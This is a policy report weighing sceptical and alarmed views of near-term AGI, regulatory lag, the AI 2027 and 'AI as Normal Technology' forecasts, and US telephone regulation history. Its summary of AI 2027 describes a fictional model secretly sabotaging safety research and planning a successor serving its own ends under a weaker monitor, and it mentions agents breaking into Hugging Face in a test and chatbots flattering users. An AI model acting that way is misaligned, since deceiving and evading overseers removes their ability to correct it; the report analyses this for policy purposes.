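# Sceptical and Alarmed Views of Near-Term AGI, and How Regulation Can Keep Pace

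## What the two sides disagree about, and why law lags behind technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A legislator voting on an AI bill this year does not know whether such a system is three years away or thirty, and experts disagree. Alarmed experts think that AGI may arrive within years and could cause a catastrophe (mass death, a severe loss of human control, or comparable damage), so legislators must act before anyone sees the harm. Sceptics answer that AGI is far off, or ill-defined, or will spread slowly even once it exists, and that nobody should base laws on the assumption that it will arrive soon.

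The arrival date of AGI matters to lawmakers because legislatures are slow. If AGI is three years away, a bill they start drafting now may be the only one in force when it comes. If it is thirty years away, the same bill may regulate a kind of machine that nobody ever builds, while the legislature does nothing about people already using today's systems for fraud and sexual deepfakes.

### Why a stricter definition gives a later date

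Part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about what the term means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refers to "most cognitive tasks", and it calls such company definitions political instruments. A system that can answer any examination question but cannot keep a project going for a month might meet DeepMind's definition and fail OpenAI's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as the central problem with the term. Because rival definitions measure different quantities, a system can count as AGI under one definition but not another, and further evidence about what it can do will not settle the matter. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day).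 The team's critics largely agreed with it about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

Defining AGI as "human-level" AI does not help much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. Beating a typical adult at most tasks is a far lower bar than beating the best specialist in every field.

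When one definition of AGI is a stricter version of another, any system that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so the stricter date can never come first. Opinions vary enormously about how much later it falls. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. Rewording the question under a single definition could shift the estimates by another ten to fifteen years. A legislator given a forecast date should therefore ask what event it refers to.

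The two sides still disagree when they share a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they all use the same definition. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has among its co-authors Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, two of the researchers who have warned most loudly about its dangers.

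### Belief about AGI and policy on AI

How soon AGI will come, how dangerous it would be and what the law should do now are separate questions, though public debate tends to treat them as one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), for example, judged AGI to be remote, based on evidence about AI progress that is now out of date. It still took the danger seriously, arguing that developers who give a very capable system a badly specified goal could get disastrous results, and that somebody will eventually have to solve that problem. In the meantime, it advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

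Someone could believe that AGI is near but mostly harmless. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecast may still disagree about policy because, for example, a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently.

Even so, people's beliefs about AI usually go with particular policies. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, sorts opinion into three camps, each with its own approach to policy. People who think AI is mostly hype regard the large risks as overrated. People who think it is a powerful but normal technology expect to manage the risks by spreading defensive systems over a couple of decades. People who expect superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans, may want a revolutionary approach to regulation. But all four combinations of belief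 about AGI and policy have had a prominent defender.

| | Wants new binding rules | Wants few new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AGI is near** | Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027* | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in 2025 |
| **Thinks AGI is far off** | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Yann LeCun, computer scientist, for years Meta's chief AI scientist |

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he became known as a forecaster. In August 2024 he and another former employee publicly criticised the company for opposing a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. LeCun opposed the same bill. Brookings quotes him as saying that general intelligence will take "years, maybe decades". He thinks governments should regulate the applications of AI and leave research and development alone.

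Some sceptics of near-term AGI, including Marcus, want strict law soon to address existing harms. He told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He based his argument on the unreliability of products already on the market.

Altman's place in the grid depends on the date. In May 2023, at the hearing where Marcus spoke, he proposed an agency to license powerful models. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in May he told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" and asked for one light federal framework. Because people change their positions, it is safer to read each entry as a statement made at a particular time. Under "few new rules", AI firms are still subject to general law on fraud,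 discrimination and dangerous products, as everyone is.

FAS suggests that legislators ask witnesses, among other things, what evidence would change their minds about a risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. I suspect most witnesses have a ready answer only to the first question.

### The pacing problem

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, whichever side is right about when AGI will arrive. This tendency is now called the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter of the book, Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, describes two causes of the problem.

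One reason law lags behind technology is that legislators write laws as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose heavier duties on states with dirtier air, and it tied the scale of duties to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it was measured, so the scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. An AI law that identifies powerful models by a fixed amount of training computation runs a similar risk.

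The other reason law lags is that legal institutions have themselves slowed down. Legislatures often act on an issue only when a crisis makes it urgent, and may then not return to it for years or decades. Agencies must produce ever more analysis for their rules to survive court challenges. Judges follow precedent, and cases take years. In 2001, the appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft noted that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it considered an eternity in the computer industry.

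One of Marchant's examples is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Its drafters believed that such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every food contained traces of a suspected carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

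This evidence consists of cases and expert complaints, and Marchant calls some of it anecdotal. The chapter contains no measurement of the speed of law against the speed of technology. Marchant also gives examples where law came, or would have come, too early. American judges and juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before anyone had collected adequate data, and in 2011 he thought rules for nanotechnology would be premature. An early rule can lock an industry into an inferior design, and law that changes slowly at least lets people plan.

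Several of his remedies build revision into the law from the start. A sunset clause makes a statute expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A periodic review requires regulators to reassess a rule on a set schedule. California tried periodic review in 1990, when it ordered carmakers to begin selling zero-emission vehicles with the 1998 model year and promised a review every two years. The reviews brought repeated delays, uncertainty and a good deal of strategic behaviour, but they also let the state adjust as it learned what manufacturers could build.

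### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would still have to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

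In hindsight, it is easy to underrate how little people knew about a technology's effects early on. Braden Allenby gives the example of the railway in the opening chapter of the pacing-problem book. Americans who lived among small local economies could hardly have foreseen the national monopolies that grew up along the tracks, let alone the laws needed to deal with them. Society later loses control because other technologies, businesses and daily habits come to depend on the new technology, and the people who profit from it defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of cars, which people began to clean up only after putting millions of polluting ones on the road.

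The article argues that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste, and regulators who understand those hazards can act before they understand the technology itself. In aviation and nuclear power, where rare disasters are hard to predict, engineers and operators built in layers of precaution. The article adds two qualifications that bear on AI. Regulators can catch up late only if the technology does no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime. Also, some of the hardest technologies to regulate are those whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined, which fairly describes a general-purpose AI model.

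Sceptics who object to rules for systems that do not exist are relying on Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, while alarmed writers who object to waiting are relying on his point that the technology is hard to control later.

Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars engage with them much less than they cite the dilemma itself. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo, a standard that can also be applied to statutes.

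### Rules before and after the harm

Lawyers distinguish between ex ante rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs, and ex post rules, which impose liability or penalties afterwards. Requiring people to pass a test before they drive alone is an ex ante rule, while making a careless driver pay damages to a cyclist he knocks down is an ex post one. In his introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, Andrew Askland draws a similar distinction between legislation and regulation, which give guidance beforehand, and courts, which resolve difficulties afterwards. The two distinctions match only roughly, because a legislature can also write the liability rule that a court later applies.

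Ex ante and ex post rules each run into a different half of Collingridge's dilemma. Whoever writes an ex ante rule has to know in advance what could go wrong, as driving examiners do and the drafters of the Delaney Clause did not. An ex post rule applies once the facts are known, but by then somebody has already been harmed, and money has to be an adequate remedy. That is a reasonable assumption about most fraud but a poor one about a catastrophe, which is why alarmed writers emphasise ex ante duties so strongly. The threat of liability can also change a firm's behaviour beforehand, if the firm expects to be caught and to be able to pay.

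Regulatory lag is the time between when a technology or harm appears and when a rule addressing it takes effect. The starting point is often arguable, as with the harm from car pollution, so this section compares the laws below using dates that are less open to dispute: when somebody formally proposed the law, when the legislature or agency adopted it, when officials could first enforce it, and when it was first revised. The gap between adoption and enforcement is especially important because a government can announce that it has regulated a technology long before any company has to change what it does. Revision can take even longer, as with the Delaney Clause, which Congress took thirty-eight years to revise.

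## Two forecasts of 2025: "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The two most widely discussed forecasts of AI's future came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which an American company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 and may lose control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against that whole way of thinking. They expected AI to become about as important as electricity or the internet, over a period of decades.

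Narayanan and Kapoor do not call themselves sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they joke that only Silicon Valley could find their view sceptical, since they compare AI to electricity in their second sentence. They count as sceptics in this report because they think AI will spread slowly, however capable it becomes.

### From automated coding to loss of control

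"AI 2027" follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI chiefly to speed up its own research. Better models write more of the research code, which speeds up work on the next models, and the company that gets this loop going first can leave its rivals behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues track the loop with a number they call the progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which the forecasters credit with about half of AI progress. They credit extra computing power with the rest, so a multiplier of ten makes overall progress only about five times faster.

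| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best model can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the top research engineers, with mediocre judgement about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does any coding task better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with people giving general direction | 10 |
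| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

The multiplier is far smaller than one would expect from the size of the AI workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster. This is because experiments still use up scarce computing power, and the model is poor at judging which ones are worth running.

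"AI 2027" dates each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that estimate according to how much AI would help. If people would need four years and AI makes the work eight times faster, the step takes six months. Each milestone speeds up the work on the next, so the gaps shrink. In the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher arrives five months after the superhuman coder. A vastly superhuman researcher follows in November 2027, and a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives only one month later.

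Speed contributes to the company's loss of control over its models, but the deeper problem is that its engineers cannot write goals into a model directly. Instead, they reward behaviour that looks good. This works well enough when they can check the result, for example by running a program, but otherwise they may reward answers that only look honest. By September 2027 the latest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than its human supervisors, who rely on an older and weaker model to watch it. Agent-4 secretly hampers the safety research that might expose it and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's own ends. The safety team becomes suspicious, but its evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down and people stay in control.

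Up to the end of 2026, the forecasters mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They acknowledge that the forecast involves more guesswork after that, and that the whole transition could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single likeliest one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI more likely than not, fell later because so much of the probability lay in a long tail of later years. Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

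### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing several things that people lump together as "AI progress". Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates the distinction with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on the model is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. The economy changes at the diffusion stage, which laboratory breakthroughs do little to speed up.

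A different obstacle slows each stage. Turning a demonstration, which only has to work once, into a reliable product can take years. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they converted to electricity. In slides about the essay, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were supposedly using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, Narayanan and Kapoor found that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

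Slow adoption would hardly affect OpenBrain, which only needs its AI to work inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also have to argue that the pace of adoption limits invention. They say that models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. Even a system that improves its own design would have to wait for that experience. This is why they say little about self-improving AI, which their critics consider the central issue. They concede in a footnote that if somebody achieves it, they are more likely to be wrong about everything.

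They distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because of the same distinction. A benchmark measures methods and is a poor guide to usefulness. Language models passed the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. They argue that such tests lack construct validity, meaning that the tests do not measure what people take them to measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a similar mistake in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still showed the profession growing for decades.

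The essay also separates intelligence from power, arguing that people dominate other species largely because of their tools and institutions. A very capable machine would therefore gain power over the world only if somebody gave it access to such things. *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to withhold or revoke that access, many of them standard in other kinds of engineering: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The essay calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, says much the same of AGI. The essay also doubts that machines can far outperform people at most tasks. Chess rewards raw computation, but the essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections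 and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

### How each forecast leads to a policy

The plot of *AI 2027* has a clear implication for lawmakers, because the decisive events happen inside one company, OpenBrain, before anybody outside can react. OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models for internal use. It has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to the public, so the institute never sees the internal ones. Competitors call for regulation in July 2027, too late to affect the outcome. The US government sets up joint oversight with the company in October, after a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. *AI 2027* is not a policy proposal and does not endorse many of the decisions in its two endings, though it says that slowing down is better than racing.

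A law that applies only after a company sells a product or somebody gets hurt would be useless in this scenario. Anyone who finds the scenario credible has reason to want rules, set in advance, on how companies train frontier models and use them internally.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead look for control at the point where AI is used. If AI does good and harm only once people use it, then hospitals, banks, employers and ordinary regulators all get a chance to shape the result. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering better evidence, and to rely on resilience for protection against catastrophe. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) suggests, for example, that governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Both measures would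 help whether or not an attacker used AI.

The essay contrasts resilience with "extraordinary" intervention, which it describes as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release and export controls on chips rank fairly low on this scale, while nonproliferation (keeping powerful models out of most people's hands) ranks high.

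"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license developers, restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and possibly control where researchers may travel. This would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. A society that relied on these restrictions would also have neglected its other defences. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the dangerous capabilities would reach everyone at once. Narayanan concludes that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come.

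This objection is strong against relying on nonproliferation alone, but weaker against a temporary restriction that gives people time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay could help defenders prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their evidence of slow adoption concerns businesses. This matters a good deal for law, because an attacker does not have to retrain staff or wait for a procurement committee. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. As a precedent, they cite automated tools for finding security flaws. These tools have been "superhuman" for years and are freely available, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure, when teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites.

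Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires legislators to pass laws and allocate money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local institutions to update their defences. It is therefore subject to the pacing problem too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, which is why a single order from the president looks so tempting.

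### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 several of the forecasters attended a workshop to pin down strong disagreements about the next few years, but to their surprise they could not. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then set out what both camps believed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it for *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft.

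The agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI", by which Kapoor and colleagues mean systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will behave more or less like a normal technology until such systems exist. They also agree that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*, so all three had moved later within seven months.

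Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High test scores alone therefore cannot show which side is right. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a score of 62.7% on puzzles where the best model in March had scored about 0.5%. Both camps had named ARC-AGI-3 among the benchmarks that AI might master.

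The shared policy list is more useful to a legislator than the shared predictions. Both camps think developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers. They also agree that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Both think a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such a burst is possible, but they accept the modest effort of looking for it. Six months later, they complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on the shared proposals.

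### Replies from critics who think AI is not normal

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have tended to accept much of what they say about the economy but dispute what they say about danger. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, observed in 2026 that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still growing. He nevertheless concluded that AI is abnormal because even its developers cannot foresee what new models will be able to do, which he thought could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs up to 2035, but says that jobs are the wrong thing to ask about. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects to comparing AI with electricity and the internet,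 arguing that AI is far harder to understand.

The unpredictability of AI's social effects supports both sides to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can foresee these effects, and they give the example of chatbots that flatter their users and may worsen delusions. They infer that governments should prepare to react rather than try to prevent specific disasters. But reacting, like any late regulation, works only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible.

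Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that humans did not evolve to forecast elections, so there is no reason to think that the best human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools as well as brains, and that good forecasters with simple software already extract nearly all the useful information in the available data. Competitions between AI and human forecasters could help settle this question, unlike most of the dispute.

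### How the forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has graded its early predictions and found that events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario. If that pace held for the whole scenario from publication onwards, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028, a delay that changes little for a legislature. The result looks worse for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. The group estimated that this speed-up had reached only 17% of what it had predicted.

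The independent measurements that both sides argue over most come from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about twelve hours. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only "at least" sixteen hours, because its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR had corrected an error in March that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

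These numbers show rapid improvement, but the *AI 2027* forecast requires even faster improvement. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, if the trend kept accelerating, AI could by March 2027 complete tasks that would take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. When METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, its time horizon was at least sixteen hours. Going from sixteen hours to a single working year of 2,000 hours within twelve months would take seven doublings, or one every 52 days. METR's fastest published estimate was one every 89 days. The real gap may be smaller, since sixteen hours is a minimum. However, the time horizon is measured at 50% reliability, which is well below the forecast's 80% and further below what an employer would accept.

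The laboratories report that AI already does much of their work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for that rating, and a company that sells AI has reasons to report a high number. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can complete tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, seven months after the scenario's date.

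As an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as evidence of a gap between capability and useful work. But it also fits *AI 2027*, in which AI masters coding well before it masters research judgement.

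Kapoor and Narayanan have adjusted to the evidence more than their critics sometimes acknowledge. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), they and three colleagues challenged a claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they wrote that there was growing evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Six months earlier, the common-ground essay had said that AI would not be capable of this before strong AGI.

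Some of their other predictions also look doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The original prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to charity is not quite that, so the prediction still holds as worded, but only just. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors, and it is debatable whether mathematics counts as science or whether the model worked independently.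 Still, I doubt the prediction will hold for two more years.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that keeping AI under control did not seem "particularly hard", even without first solving the problem of its goals. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which suggests that control is hard, at least for the people currently responsible for it. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

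The economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), from MIT Sloan, describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software developers. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The effect shrank at each step from writing code to having users, as Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

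Customers, however, seem to be spending more on AI than *AI 2027* projected, which was $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain in 2026. In August, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's sales were running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July. That figure comes from one unnamed source and scales a short period's sales up to a full year, but even a generous discount would leave it above the forecast. A modest number of heavy users could account for much of the spending.

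### What surveys of experts can tell a legislator

The two teams of forecasters have arguments to defend, so a survey of a wider range of experts is a useful comparison. The 2023 survey in the RAND report came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2047 median was their combined estimate of when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answers also gave a 10% chance of this by 2027. A similar survey a year earlier had put the median at 2060.

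*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its own panel in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The typical expert therefore gave about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

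These surveys should make a legislator doubt anyone who is certain about 2027, but they are not a reason to ignore early dates. The AI Impacts survey predates most of the models in this section, and researchers are not necessarily good forecasters of their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2027 would also be large enough to plan for if the consequences might be catastrophic.

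### Capability speed and adoption speed

Much of the dispute over law depends on two growth rates. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that METR's time horizon, measured at a stricter 80% success rate, was doubling about every four months. At that pace, the length of task that AI can handle would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. METR's full series since 2019 gives a slower doubling time of 196.5 days, which would mean about 5.6 doublings in three years, or about a 48-fold increase.

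Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon, the slower trend would reach about fourteen working weeks after three years, and the faster one about three working years. Both figures are extrapolations from trends that could change, and METR's tasks cannot currently measure horizons close to either length.

Adoption is much slower. The share of US firms using AI, as measured by the same Census question, rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept rising by about half a percentage point a month, it would reach 40% in another three years.

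The comparison slightly favours the sceptics, because the share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100%, while task length has no upper limit. A firm with one chatbot subscription also counts the same as one that uses agents to run its accounts department.

The alarmed want law to keep pace with capability, because they think a model could do irreversible damage before most firms have tried it. Sceptics think most harms and benefits appear only when people use AI, so they want law to keep pace with adoption. Suppose a statute takes two years to get from proposal to enforcement. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time, while the share of firms using AI would rise by about twelve percentage points.

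## How American telephone regulation dealt with computers, 1934 to 2025

In 2025 an American court decided how the law should treat broadband, using categories that date from 1980, when a home computer could reach the outside world only over a telephone line. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio in the United States, had drawn up those categories after an earlier attempt failed. In 1996 Congress wrote a version of them into statute, and after that the FCC could argue about what they meant but could not replace them.

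### The 1934 Act and the telephone monopoly

Congress created the FCC in the Communications Act of 1934 and gave it authority over interstate communication by wire and radio. Railways that carry goods for the public have to serve everyone on fair terms, and Congress applied the same idea to companies that carry messages for the public, known as common carriers. Under Title II, a common carrier must charge just and reasonable rates and may not unreasonably favour one customer over another. The carrier files its prices and conditions with the FCC in a document called a tariff, and anyone who thinks a tariff is unlawful can complain to the agency.

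AT&T, the dominant carrier, had a monopoly through its Bell System that included the equipment in customers' homes. Its tariff banned subscribers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) later noted that the telephone company had been the only local supplier of telephones and similar equipment, at rates set by state regulators. The ban would also have stopped people from plugging in their own modems, which let computers exchange data over a telephone line.

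### Carterfone and the right to attach a device

The first successful challenge to the ban concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece and muffled the speaker's voice. A federal appeals court ruled in 1956 that AT&T could not stop subscribers from using their telephones in ways that helped them and harmed nobody else. The FCC then ordered AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. In April 1957 AT&T filed a new tariff that still barred customers from connecting other equipment to the network, and the FCC let it take effect. For years afterwards, when people asked about attachments, the agency cited the ban without questioning it.

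Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It let someone with a two-way radio, on an oil rig for example, talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines with a Carterfone, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter had still sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

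Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC, which ordered a hearing in October 1966. By then the ban was hindering firms that wanted to send computer data by telephone. History of Computer Communications quotes FCC official Strassburg as saying that the agency used the case to revisit the whole policy.

AT&T argued that a company responsible for the telephone system had to control every part of it. It said that if outsiders supplied equipment, nobody would be fully responsible for faults, and the suppliers would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but thought a general ban on outside connecting devices was wise. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the general ban because the commissioners saw no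 evidence that AT&T had to ban harmless devices to run the network properly. They chose not to make an exception for the Carterfone alone, since that would have left every other manufacturer to fight its own case. Telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude devices that did real damage.

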